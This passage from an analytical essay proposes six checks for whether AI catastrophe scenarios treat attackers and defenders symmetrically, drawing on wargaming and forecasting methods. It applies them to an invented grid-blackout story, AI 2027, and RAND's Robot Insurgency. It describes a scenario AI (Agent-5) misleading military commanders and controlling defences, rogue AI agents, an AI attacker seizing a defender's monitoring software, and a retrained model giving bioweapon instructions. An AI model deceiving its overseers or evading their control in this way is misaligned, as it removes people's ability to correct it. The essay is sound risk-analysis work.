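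Emissions in the 2000s had been tracking the highest rates that the panel considered, which made the result look prescient. It looks less so now. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that the highest-emission futures had become increasingly unlikely, partly because clean energy had become so cheap. Their argument doesn't refute the consistency test, which never measured likelihood. But scores for what promotes or hinders coal depend on the expected cost of solar panels, so they become outdated as that expectation changes. Scores about attackers and hospitals will become outdated at least as quickly.

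The same exercise on AI scenarios might turn up neglected futures. In many existing stories the attacker gets far ahead, and in some the defence wins, but a search through all the combinations could find others, such as a world where both sides have excellent AI and the attacks succeed anyway because nobody repaired the water system. Kemp-Benedict, who reviewed the climate study, thought the method would be even more useful combined with techniques that ensure variety, since the most consistent scenarios could all be similar.

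The method also doesn't show how long an inconsistent scenario could last, which matters more for AI than for climate. Schweizer interprets consistent scenarios as self-reinforcing long-term trends and inconsistent ones as unstable or transitional. In the hospital example, the story that failed the check could still describe 2031 well if the models became public that January and the hospitals needed two years to install anything. A low score is evidence that the gap won't last, but many attackers need only an afternoon to exploit it.

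### A weapon and its enemy on the same date

The US military ties its threat forecasts to dates. A new tank or fighter may take 15 years to develop, so a design that would beat today's enemy may be obsolete when the first unit gets it. Each large programme therefore needs a threat report specific to its weapon. Programme managers use the report to judge their needs against the enemy's likely capabilities on the date the weapon first becomes operational, according to AcqNotes' *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) Report*. Analysts have commonly projected the threat a further ten years, because the weapon also has to survive its years in service.

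In outline, the steps are these:

1. Fix the date on which the weapon will enter service.
2. Estimate what the enemy will have by then, including ways to disable this particular weapon.
3. Compare the design with that estimate and look for gaps.
4. Name the enemy developments that would make the weapon ineffective, watch for them, and reopen the assessment if one occurs.

Department of Defense policy applies the same report to cybersecurity, where a programme's protections have to respond to the specific threats it identifies.

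The Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, shows why the date matters. The US Army specified it in the 1970s to protect armoured units. By the mid-1980s, Soviet helicopters could fire missiles from beyond the gun's range of about 4 kilometres. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun in 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion, saying it didn't meet the growing threat. Its poor test results were also a reason.

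Weapons planning has a shared timeline constraint, which puts both sides of a scenario on the same date so that planners don't pit their future weapon against today's enemy. AI scenario writers tend to make the opposite mistake, pitting a future attacker against today's hospitals, and the same constraint would correct it.

Military analysts can also watch weapons being built, because satellites can photograph a shipyard and a new submarine takes years to finish. Satellites can't show what a rogue AI is able to do, and a rival's software might improve within weeks. A projection also has to include how the enemy will respond to the new weapon, which is hard to predict for a country and harder for an AI that may understand the defences better than the people who built them. In a scenario that passes this check, both sides have technology from the same date, but the author may still have guessed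 wrong about what each side will have by then.

### Umpires who protect one side

Players can only discover that a plan fails if the umpires let it fail. The standard example of umpires preventing this is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million American exercise that combined live forces with computer simulation to test how the United States might fight in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so the Americans couldn't intercept them, then struck first with many missiles and small boats. In the usual account, he sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier.

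The controllers refloated the fleet and carried on. By Van Riper's account, they also ordered him to switch on radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and forbade him to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. He stopped commanding his side in protest, and the Americans won.

Officers who ran the exercise denied rigging it. They had thousands of real troops waiting to train and couldn't send everyone home after the first attack. Some defenders add that the simulation was unfair to the fleet because it placed the ships unrealistically close to shore and let small boats carry weapons too heavy for them. But the military command later acknowledged in its own report that the controllers had restricted the enemy's free play to the point where the ending was scripted.

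Both accounts could be largely right. Refloating the fleet makes sense if the aim is to train sailors, and a software flaw may have caused the sinking. But it would be a mistake to treat the eventual victory as evidence that the American plan worked.

Japanese officers had done something similar in May 1942, when they rehearsed the attack on Midway. An umpire, Masatake Okumiya, rolled dice for an attack by American bombers and got nine hits, enough to sink two aircraft carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was in charge, cut the hits to three, so only the *Kaga* sank. The *Kaga* was then back in play for the next part of the game. A month later American aircraft sank both ships, along with the other two carriers in the Japanese force.

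The story comes largely from a book that Okumiya wrote with Mitsuo Fuchida, an airman whose account of the battle historians have since found unreliable in several places. Okumiya rolled the dice himself, so his account of the game is at least first-hand. The story is less damning than it sounds, because bombers based on Midway hit no carriers in the real battle, and aircraft from American carriers did the damage. Three hits was therefore a closer estimate than nine of what land-based bombers could do. Raising the *Kaga* is harder to defend, because it let the planners avoid asking what they would do without it.

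In these two games, the umpires protected the side whose plan they were testing. AI exercises can instead favour the attacker, as when the designers decide before play begins that the rogue agents will spread in the second turn. In both cases, the umpires should record each time they overrule a result, why they did so, and which side gained. That still won't catch much in a written scenario, where the author is the umpire and also plays every side, because readers never see the version in which the defence worked and so can't tell that the author ruled it out.

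Software umpires won't remove the problem either, because a language model can be a biased judge. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes borrowing the practices of traditional wargame umpires to improve evaluations judged by AI.

### Changing one assumption at a time

In January 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a better model, *The First Battle of the Next War*. The report describes a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, which Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran 24 times. They started with a base case using the assumptions they thought most likely, then changed some of those assumptions in further runs, called excursions.

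The United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion in most runs, though they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. When Taiwan had to fight alone, China won. The results also depended heavily on American access to bases in Japan, which is more a political assumption than a technological one.

Another excursion concerned whether a common American cruise missile, the JASSM-ER, could hit ships at sea, which public documents didn't make clear. If it could, the United States had thousands of missiles to use on the invasion fleet. Otherwise, it had only a few hundred of a more specialised type. An author writing just one scenario would have had to pick an answer, and few readers would have noticed the choice.

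RAND's older series on information warfare shows why the base case has to stay fixed. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) report in *Strategic Information Warfare* that they ran their exercise about a cyberwar with Iran six times in 1995, revising it as they went. This helped them refine their ideas, but if the players reached a different conclusion in June than in January, nobody could tell whether the new script or the new players had caused it.

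Language models can play the same game over and over, which makes excursions much easier to run. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had models play two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis. The models avoided war, and did so again when League and Dawson gave Red some new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

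If this holds up, the attacker's goal mattered more in that game than its extra weapons, which is a useful warning for anyone who audits only technology. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't identify the cause. They mention an earlier study by Kenneth Payne in which models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Payne's models chose from a menu of moves, while League and Dawson's could do anything, and the two games also handled goals differently. League and Dawson therefore want researchers to run control games, in which nothing is changed, to measure how much the results vary anyway. They say most wargames that claim to be analytical don't do enough of this.

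Others argued in 2026 that anyone who relies on a wargame run with language models should first produce a safety case that outsiders can audit. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is fit for a particular use. Here it might have to show that the models aren't biased towards one side and that small changes in wording don't reverse the outcome. That would help readers trust the models playing the game, but readers still couldn't tell whether the designers had assigned technologies fairly unless the safety case also covered the script.

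AI scenarios contain so many assumptions that running excursions for every combination is impractical. Changing ten yes-or-no assumptions one at a time takes only ten reruns, but there are 1,024 possible combinations. Testing assumptions one at a time can miss changes that matter only together. For example, better AI might help hospitals only if regulators also suspend a rule against installing it. A designer who tried each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither helps.

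### The assumptions nobody wrote down

An excursion can only test an assumption that somebody has noticed. Intelligence analysts use the key assumptions check to find the others. The US government's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual of such techniques, sets out four steps:

1. Write down the current conclusion.
2. List every premise, stated or not, that has to be true for it to hold.
3. Ask of each one why it must be true, and whether it would stay true in all conditions.
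4. Keep only the premises that the conclusion can't do without, and work out what information would undermine them.

The primer's example is the sniper attacks in the Washington area in October 2002. Investigators and commentators widely assumed that the killer was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The police eventually arrested two Black suspects, a man and a teenager, in a blue Chevrolet sedan. Asking why the sniper had to be alone, or had to own a van, might have widened the search. The example is instructive but too easy, because the case had already been solved when it was chosen for the primer.

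There is little evidence that the check improves judgements. In a RAND study of structured techniques in American intelligence, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016) found that the agencies had made little effort to measure whether the techniques worked. In the small sample of reports they reviewed, those that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications. That is useful in a scenario exercise, but it doesn't show that the techniques make forecasts more accurate.

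Challenging assumptions can also make a forecast worse. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, re-examine its estimates of Soviet strength. The panel found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that it might have done so undetected. That was reasonable to suggest about a secretive enemy, but by that reasoning a lack of evidence could never count against an attacker's having a technology. A writer reasons the same way when they give a rogue AI an unexplained weapon because nobody can prove it won't have one.

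For an AI scenario, the second step would be the most useful. "The AI causes a pandemic in 2031" depends on premises about vaccines, air filters, rival AIs and how long people take to react, some of which the author may not have considered. Participants in RAND's 1995 exercises did consider one premise about defence. Molander and colleagues report that some hoped cyberspace would develop robust defences without much government help, because people would attack it constantly. The researchers accepted that this could happen, but noted that dependence on computers might grow faster than the defences. They couldn't settle the question, but their report made it explicit.

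The check works less well when all the participants agree. If they all expect superintelligence to overcome any obstacle, they may never list that as a premise. Inviting an epidemiologist or a water company manager would probably reveal more gaps than repeating the four steps.

### How much does the new model add?

Researchers who study AI misuse have a framework of their own, and it is the only one of these methods that asks directly about defences. Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, were dealing with claims that open-weight models would help criminals. They argued that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, older software and closed models. Their framework has six steps:

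1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Show evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The 2024 paper applied its framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. Only one, a 2023 study of AI-generated sexual images of children, was complete. The other six usually described the threat well but did less on the framework's later steps. The paper makes clear that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but such a study can't show by itself that open models increase the danger.

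Governments and companies have since adopted the idea, often only in part. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used marginal risk in its July 2024 report on open-weight models, which recommended monitoring these models for now instead of restricting them. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025 after deliberately training a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It found that this version might slightly exceed existing open models in biology but didn't substantially advance what was possible. That comparison addresses the fourth step but has much less to do with the third and fifth, since a laboratory can compare two models without learning anything about vaccine factories.

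The third and fifth steps would improve most AI catastrophe scenarios. An author who had to describe existing defences and then consider how easily people could add new ones would be unlikely to leave hospitals with 2026 technology by accident.

However, the framework measures one model against the present. A scenario may cover five years and 50 models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. If ten successive releases each raised the chance of a successful attack by 10%, none would look alarming next to its predecessor, but together they would multiply the chance by about 2.6. Someone therefore has to keep the original baseline and check at each date which of the easy defences people have built. The framework also covers only people who misuse a model. It has no step for an AI that pursues its own aims, or for defenders who may be relying on that same AI.

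## Which checks would catch an unexplained asymmetry?

To compare both sides' technology throughout an AI scenario, an auditor has to combine parts of several of these methods, as the audit below does. This combination is new, no professional body has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether scenarios that pass the audit make better forecasts or better games.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on what good AI risk modelling should involve. It also notes that most current models show one likely attack "against an assumed defender posture", although attackers and defenders both change their methods, sometimes within hours.

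*Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026) lists criteria that scenario planners use, including consistency, plausibility, usefulness and novelty. These apply to a scenario as a whole, so someone auditing its technology assumptions needs narrower questions.

An invented story can illustrate all the steps. On 1 January 2029, criminals steal an unreleased AI model that can find hidden flaws in the controllers that run electricity substations. In May they try it on a small town, which loses power for a day. On 1 October they black out the whole country, whose grid operators still have the security tools of 2026.

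### Start with a dated list

The auditor first lists every capability in the story, with its date, who has it and what else it would make possible.

| Date | Capability | Who has it | What else it would make possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2029 | AI that finds hidden flaws in substation controllers | The criminals and the model's developer | Finding the same flaws for the grid's operators |
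| May 2029 | AI that turns a flaw into a working attack | The criminals | Testing whether a repair stops the attack |
| October 2029 | AI agents that attack 1,200 substations at once | The criminals | Managing repairs at 1,200 substations at once |
| All year | Security tools from 2026, and switches that work by hand | The grid operators | Restoring some power without computers |

The first row already reveals a problem, because the developer still has the model after the theft and the story never mentions it again.

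Working backwards from the catastrophe can reveal capabilities that the scenario's author never mentioned. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps each risk from a hazard, through an event, to the harm. It treats a model's capabilities as the hazard because they are dual-use (able to do good or harm), and the last column of the list applies the same idea. In the substation story, getting into 1,200 networks unnoticed and keeping the criminals' own computers running once the power is off are both steps before the blackout, so they belong on the list too.

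Entries have to be specific enough to audit. "Advanced AI" is too vague, and so is "criminals", which could mean six people with $50,000 or an organisation with its own laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It recommends that AI developers fill in this profile before they design a safety test, so that the profile limits their later choices. Scenario authors could do the same, and should describe the defenders in equal detail.

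The list should include only the capabilities on which the scenario's ending depends, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the list. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. With 40 capabilities, an auditor would have 780 pairs to consider.

### Six checks

The auditor then applies six checks to the list. The shared timeline constraint comes from weapons planning, and the adaptation check comes from the AI Futures Project's equilibrium test. The other four adapt ideas from wargames, consistency analysis and published criticism of scenarios.

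| Check | Question | What counts as failure | What would explain the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric diffusion | When does each capability reach the other side? | It never does, or arrives late, for no stated reason | A cause that lasts as long as the gap |
| Shared timeline constraint | Do both sides' tools belong to the same date and follow from the same rate of progress? | One side has the technology of 2029 and the other that of 2026 | A reason why progress is slower in one side's kind of work |
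| Implied technology | If this world can do X, can it also do Y? | Y needs nothing beyond X and somebody wants it, but it doesn't exist | A missing ingredient, or somebody who suppresses Y |
| Equal friction | If regulation, factories or human slowness delay one side, do they delay the other? | An obstacle stops one side and disappears for the other | A reason why the obstacle affects only one side |
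| Adaptation | Do defenders respond to warnings, and attackers to defences? | Someone has a warning, a motive and the means to act, but does nothing | Secrecy, a false lead or a dispute over who pays |
| Role reversal | Would the author still accept the story if the sides swapped tools? | The author would object, for a reason that applies equally to the original | A lasting difference between the sides other than technology |

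All six checks apply to both sides. If the scenario gave the grid operators a very capable repair agent, the auditor would ask when the criminals could get it and what they would do with it.

### Lags and calendars

To check for symmetric diffusion, the auditor writes a lag beside every capability, even if it is zero or "never". The two sides' lags can differ, and "never" is acceptable if the cause of the lag lasts. For example, grid operators know their own network's layout, which the criminals might never learn.

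A story can pass this check and still break the shared timeline constraint. Suppose the developer lends its model to the grid operators in April, but the author uses a 2026 survey of engineers to set how long each repair takes to write. The operators then have the same AI as the criminals, but they write repairs no faster than they would without it.

To apply the constraint, the auditor finds the rate of progress assumed for the attacker's technology and uses the same rate for the defenders. For example, the Government Office for Science cites measurements of the longest software tasks that leading AI models can complete about half the time. The length of these tasks rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. An author who continues that trend for another year gives the criminals an AI that can handle tasks 16 times as long.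 Writing a repair is also a software task, so the same trend should speed it up.

The trend wouldn't shorten a technician's drive to the substation, and the Office warns that the measurement doesn't imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work. An author may therefore reasonably use a slower rate for physical jobs, but the same rate should apply to the criminals' physical tasks.

### What else could this world do?

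The implied technology check is the easiest to abuse, because an imaginative critic can argue that almost any invention implies almost any other. An AI that can find a flaw in a controller can find the same flaw for the controller's owner, but that doesn't imply it could design a flawless controller, let alone manufacture one.

Three questions keep the inference short:

1. Does Y depend on the same knowledge as X?
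2. Does Y need any material, machine or permission that X doesn't?
3. Does anyone with access to X want Y enough to pay for it?

Buterin argues that an AI able to build factories across the countryside could also install air filters. His argument does well on the first two questions. Kokotajlo replies that the AIs in his story don't want people to have the filters, which concerns the third question.

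This check can also strengthen the attacker. Jackson and colleagues think that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. An auditor who adds the repairs that the stolen model makes possible should therefore also add the better concealment.

The scenario may also include a different defence from the one the auditor expects. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo observes that people deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. A scenario without secure substations might still have excellent police, or generators in every hospital. The auditor should check whether anything else protects against the same threat before marking the defence as missing.

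### The same obstacles for both sides

Authors often describe the defenders' obstacles in detail and leave out the attackers'. In the substation story, an author might spend a page on safety regulations and union rules but only a sentence on the criminals reaching 1,200 sites. Equal friction means asking about the same kinds of obstacle on both sides, such as permission, money, construction, staff and testing, though the delays need not be equal. Criminals don't apply for permits, but they have to avoid the police, trust one another and buy controllers to practise on.

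Experiments could measure some of these delays. In Balassone and colleagues' 15-minute contests, patches took effect at once. The researchers recommend gradually introducing realistic obstacles, such as patches that go out in stages or conflict with other software, and recording how long each side takes to succeed as well as whether it does. Scenario authors could then use the results instead of guessing both sides' delays.

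### Warnings and responses

To check adaptation, the auditor marks every event that should have alarmed someone, then looks for what that person did next. In the substation story, a town loses power in May, but the operators change nothing before October. This would make sense if investigators had blamed a storm or the operators had spent the summer arguing about who should pay, but the story includes neither explanation.

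A defender who responds can greatly change the result. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker facing no defender took over 11 of 13 machines on a simulated company network in just over four hours. On another network, where an AI defender blocked every technique it tried, the attacker took over no machines. The change of network may explain some of the difference. The defender also started 30 minutes before the attacker, which an auditor should record as an asymmetry in the defender's favour.

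A defender that responds can still fail. In another run, the attacker took over the defender's monitoring software because the defender hadn't changed its default password. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) first models cyberattacks on finance with both sides' abilities fixed, then lets both improve. The attacker's advantage in causing rare, system-wide losses is larger when both improve. So a scenario without the static-defender assumption can still end in catastrophe.

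### Swapping the tools

In the reversed substation story, the grid operators get the new AI on 1 January and the criminals have only the tools of 2026. The criminals hear about the operators' AI in May, don't try to get anything similar and are still sending the same clumsy emails in October. Most authors would find that hard to believe. If they object that criminals would respond within nine months, they should explain why the operators in the original story don't.

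Some differences remain after the swap. The operators must obey the law, maintain service and protect 1,200 sites, while the criminals may need only a few openings. These differences don't explain why the operators' tools are three years old.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison experimentally in *Cybersecurity AI: A Game-Theoretic AI for Guiding Attack and Defense*. They gave advice from a program based on game theory to a team's attacking AI, its defending AI, or both. In one type of contest, the team's performance fell when only its attacker got the advice, and the researchers concluded that advising the attacker couldn't make up for an unadvised defence. A scenario has no measured results, so the role reversal check depends on the author's honesty. It works better if someone who dislikes the story's conclusion also reads the reversed version.

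### How many substations have protection by October?

Suppose the author accepts these criticisms and lets the operators improve. They get the model on 1 April, three months after the criminals. Engineers need four months to turn it into a tested repair, so the rollout begins on 1 August. Technicians then install the repair at an even pace over 12 months. With January as month 0 and the attack in month 9,

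share protected = (month of attack − access lag − build time) / rollout time.

A result below zero counts as 0%, and one above one counts as 100%.

| Assumption | Month when the repair is ready | Share protected in month 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access lag of 3 months, build time of 4, rollout of 12 | 7 | 2/12, or 17% |
| No access lag | 4 | 5/12, or 42% |
| Original lag, but a 24-month rollout | 7 | 2/24, or 8% |
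| Static defender | Never | 0% |

The author has fixed a serious fault in the story, but the fix protects only 17% of the substations, so the blackout may well still happen. How much the static-defender assumption matters depends on when the criminals attack. In month 6 it would make no difference, because the operators wouldn't have protected any substations yet. In month 13 the story would have 0% of substations protected instead of 50%, and from month 19 it would have 0% instead of 100%.

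These figures assume that the rollout proceeds at an even pace and that every repair works. Real rollouts often start slowly and leave a few difficult sites until last. With a slow start, fewer than 17% of substations would have protection after two months.

### Which number decides the ending?

The author next has to decide how much protection would defeat the attack. Suppose the grid stays up if 40% of substations have the repair, because the criminals then can't disable enough of the rest. For each parameter, the auditor can hold the others fixed and solve the formula for the value at which the ending changes. The last column gives the corresponding values for a grid that needs 60%.

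| Parameter | Value in the story | Value that protects 40% | Value that protects 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access lag | 3 months | 0.2 months | None, since even zero gives only 42% |
| Build time | 4 months | 1.2 months | None, since even zero gives only 50% |
| Rollout time | 12 months | 5 months | 3.3 months |
| Month of attack | 9 | 11.8 | 14.2 |

The ending depends on a parameter if the evidence allows a value that would change the ending. Operators might get the best model almost at once if its developer cooperates, so the access lag could decide the ending when the threshold is 40%. Rollout time could also decide it, since updates to industrial equipment seem to take anything from months to years. Cutting build time to five weeks looks harder if engineers have to test the repair for safety.

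At 60%, no improvement in access would save the grid by itself, so the author should focus on explaining why technicians need a year rather than on arguing about who gets the model first.

Changing one parameter by a month is a less reliable test, because some parameters can change by much more than others. Shortening the access lag by a month protects another 8% of substations, while shortening the rollout by a month protects less than 2%. The rollout therefore looks unimportant, even though it could fall by eight or nine months and the access lag can fall by only three before it reaches zero.

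The auditor should also test a few changes together. Immediate access alone gives 42% and a six-month rollout alone gives 33%, both below 60%, but the two together give 83%.

The formula also leaves out the time needed to discover a flaw, which *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* treats as a separate bottleneck. If the operators in the substation story haven't found the flaw the criminals use, sending out more technicians won't help.

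### Which 17%?

A threshold for the average makes sense only if every substation matters equally. Suppose 24 of the 1,200 are so important that losing any one would black out much of the country. The technicians repair 100 substations a month, so they have finished 200 by October.

The average in October is 17% whatever order they visit the substations in. If the order is random, about four of the 24 most important substations have protection then, and the criminals can choose among the other 20. If they start with those 24, all are safe after about a week. If they leave the 24 until last because those are the hardest to take out of service, none is safe until July 2030.

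Even a high average can be misleading. If 90% of substations have been repaired in random order, the chance that all 24 are among them is only about 8%.

An author therefore has to say who gets protection first, and the most important sites may not be the quickest to get it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal to give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, treats "low-maturity critical actors" as a separate group. One example is a small water company that has nobody to install the repair, even though a city may depend on it. If defenders like this are protected last, the national average level of protection could rise for months while the danger hardly falls.

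Defenders may still be vulnerable after the rollout is finished. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) distinguishes eventual protection against each attack from complete protection at a single time. By August 2030 every substation has the repair for the flaws of 2029, but the criminals may have found others. An author who writes that the defenders "caught up" should say which attacks they can stop, and when.

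### Recording the results

Each check gets one of four marks:

- Pass: the story treats both sides alike on this point.
- Explained: it treats them differently and gives a cause that accounts for the whole difference.
- Not stated: a reader can't tell whether there is a difference.
- Fail: there is a difference, and the story gives no cause, or gives one that doesn't last long enough or contradicts something else.

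Auditors should label each fail as an omission or a contradiction, since an author can often fix an omission in one sentence. These are the marks for the original substation story and for a revised draft.

| Check | Original | Revised draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric diffusion | Fail: the developer has the model and shares it with nobody | Explained: the developer notices the theft in March and gives operators access in April |
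| Shared timeline constraint | Fail: criminals use 2029 tools and operators 2026 tools | Pass: both use 2029 tools |
| Implied technology | Fail: AI can manage 1,200 attacks but no repairs | Explained: a controller accepts new software only after a technician turns a key on site |
| Equal friction | Not stated: nobody knows how the criminals tested their attack | Pass: both sides spend months on tests |
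| Adaptation | Fail: operators ignore the blackout in May | Not stated: operators may or may not start with the 24 most important sites |
| Role reversal | Fail: the author wouldn't believe in such passive criminals | Explained: operators have to protect every important site, and criminals need only one |

An explanation for an asymmetry can still be false, so the auditor needs evidence about whether a developer would plausibly take until March to notice the theft. The AI Futures Project suggests that people writing policy proposals ask how far they had to contort the story to make the proposal matter. The same question applies to a scenario author who needs five separate excuses to keep the new AI away from the grid.

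Explanations should come from the scenario itself, including its footnotes. If the author supplies one later in an interview or a comment, the auditor records it separately and doesn't change the original mark, because earlier readers didn't have that explanation. An author may also leave something out on purpose, as the Government Office for Science did with British policy. The auditor marks such an omission "not stated" and records the author's reason beside it.

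The auditor shouldn't just add up the marks, because a story with five trivial fails may be sounder than one with a single fail on which the whole story depends. The AI Futures Project admits that scenarios don't show readers which details are "load-bearing", so the auditor should add a column for whether repairing the fault changes the ending. In the revised story with a 40% threshold, the access lag has an explanation but also decides the ending, so it deserves more scrutiny than a fail that doesn't affect the ending.

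Two people should do the audit separately and compare their marks. Where they disagree, they have probably made different assumptions about the story, which are useful to find. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue for building several risk models, because disagreements between the models help reveal which assumptions matter most. They also report that workshop participants had doubts about very detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. The evidence on industrial equipment is thin, so the 17% in the example means only "a small minority".

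### Checking a wargame before anyone plays

A wargame designer can do all this before play begins. The capability list needs a row for each team in each turn. In Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues told players that present conditions continued unless the scenario specified otherwise. Such a rule shortens the list, because the designer only has to write down the exceptions and ask who else would have each one.

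Someone from the other side should read the list. NATO's wargaming handbook recommends involving the opposing team's players in designing the scenario. For an AI game, this could mean asking a grid engineer whether operators would really do nothing after the blackout in May.

Designers can give defenders equipment that doesn't exist yet. The UK government's *Wargaming Handbook* describes how the German army, which had few forces between the world wars, held map exercises with units it didn't have. A designer who invents an AI attacker for 2029 can also invent repair tools for the operators to use that year.

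Rulings introduce most of the delays in a game. A ruling can come from a computer simulation, fixed tables, an expert or a vote among the players, and NATO accepts any of these if players and readers find it credible. NATO also warns against using combat tables from the industrial age to decide future digital battles. An umpire who uses a 2026 survey to decide how quickly operators repair substations in 2029 makes the same mistake.

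The designer of a substation game could write these rulings in advance:

- Operators get the model in month 3, or in month 1 if they ask the developer for it in the first turn.
- The repair takes four months to build.
- The rollout takes 12 months, or six if the government pays for twice as many technicians.
- When the criminals attack a substation, the umpire rolls a die to see whether it has the repair.

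If the players do nothing special, one substation in six has the repair by month 9, so only a roll of 1 saves it. If they ask for early access, the share rises to a third, and a roll of 1 or 2 saves it. If they also pay for the technicians, the share rises to two thirds, and a roll of 4 or less saves it. The players can now see how their decisions affect the ending. If they ask to start with the most important substations, the umpire should keep a separate list of those instead of rolling for them.

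The British handbook recommends that outcomes and the reasons for them be open to scrutiny, and warns that umpires can become the "dominant player". It allows designers to depart from its guidelines for a "good – and noted – reason". For example, a designer who needs the blackout to happen because the exercise is about restoring power can write that down as the reason.

Unequal information can also be a good design choice. The handbook describes a Royal Navy unit that, from 1942, used games to study submarine attacks on convoys. The officers who played the escorts looked through a screen that restricted their view, and the designers hid the submarines' tracks from them because real captains couldn't see submarines either. The games helped the unit work out that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships.

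Excursions can then test whatever remains uncertain. The designer might run the basic substation game, then one version with no access lag, one with a 24-month rollout and one with a static defender. The British handbook cautions that wargames aren't reproducible, so each version needs several runs. Three two-hour runs of each of the four versions would take 24 hours.

A designer with time for only one excursion can use the formula to choose it. If the grid needs 60% protection, changing only the access lag won't reach that level, and the players would spend two hours finding that out. A version with a three-month rollout would protect 67% of substations by month 9, so it would test whether players would pay for the extra technicians before any blackout had happened.

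## What do the checks find in published cases, and where do they fail?

The race ending of *AI 2027* and RAND's Robot Insurgency favour the attacker, while Buterin's world of sensors and filters favours the defenders. All three have gaps, and every fail in the table below is an omission rather than a contradiction. The marks are based on what each author published at the time, and if a case deserves two marks on one check, the table gives the worse one.

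| Check | *AI 2027*, race ending | Robot Insurgency | Buterin's defended world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetric diffusion | Fail: American rivals are months behind OpenBrain, then vanish from the story | Fail: the rogue agents have new AI, and the government never gets any | Not stated: there is a second-best AI, but no named owner |
| Shared timeline constraint | Pass: medicine, robots and weapons all speed up together | Fail: the agents are new, and everything else dates from spring 2025 | Pass: both sides have the technology of 2030 |
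| Implied technology | Fail: most diseases have cures, but nothing detects a new one | Not stated: the agents' makers may have AI that could help | Pass: filters need nothing that the factories lack |
| Equal friction | Explained: an arms race frees factories from the red tape that slows medicines | Not stated: the agents may or may not have met obstacles | Fail: homes get filters as fast as open land gets factories |
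| Adaptation | Fail: officials hear about AI bioweapons in 2027 but arm only against missiles and drones | Not stated: the second turn is the same whatever players do | Fail: the AI watches the defences go in and keeps to its plan |
| Role reversal | Pass: the authors also expect the strongest AI to win when it is on humanity's side | Fail: few people would accept a government AI that cleans up the world's networks in a week | Explained: a program's owner can fix its bugs before release, whoever has the better AI |

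Another auditor could reasonably change several of these marks, because Buterin wrote an argument rather than a dated story and RAND's report only summarises its script. The full script might settle some of the "not stated" entries.

### The disease that no general asked about

Officials in *AI 2027* get a clear warning about biological weapons three years before the attack. In July 2027 an outside tester retrains Agent-3-mini, a cheap public model, on published bioweapons data, and the retrained model gives amateurs frighteningly good instructions. The government believes that terrorists who got a copy of the model would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

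The AI Futures Project explains why nobody acts on this. The model resists misuse while it stays on OpenBrain's servers, and by December people remember AI bioweapons as a scare that came to nothing. This explanation covers terrorists but not China. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China's AI is designing terrifying new weapons, and they respond with drones and missile interceptors. An enemy with a superintelligence could also design a disease, so some general would surely have asked about air filters. Agent-5 might have diverted the commanders from the subject, since they rely on its account of the threat. Adding a clause that says so would change the mark to "explained".

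The ending would stay the same, though, because Agent-5 or its successor would still control any defence the generals ordered. The scenario's omission of American rivals is the failure that could change the ending.

The role reversal mark may surprise people who think *AI 2027* is stacked against humanity. *AI 2027* also includes a slowdown ending, which starts from the same vote and gives a best guess at how people might stay in control. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo writes that it may be fine for weaker AIs to be misaligned as long as the most powerful ones aren't. He could be wrong to expect the strongest AI to win, but he expects it whichever side that AI is on.

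### Who would install Buterin's filters?

Buterin's essay lets defenders use the technology available in their world, which is its strongest point and the area where *AI 2027* does worst. But he doesn't say who would build the defences or when. He only suggests some candidates, by recommending publicly funded AI projects and hoping governments will choose local and open-source systems.

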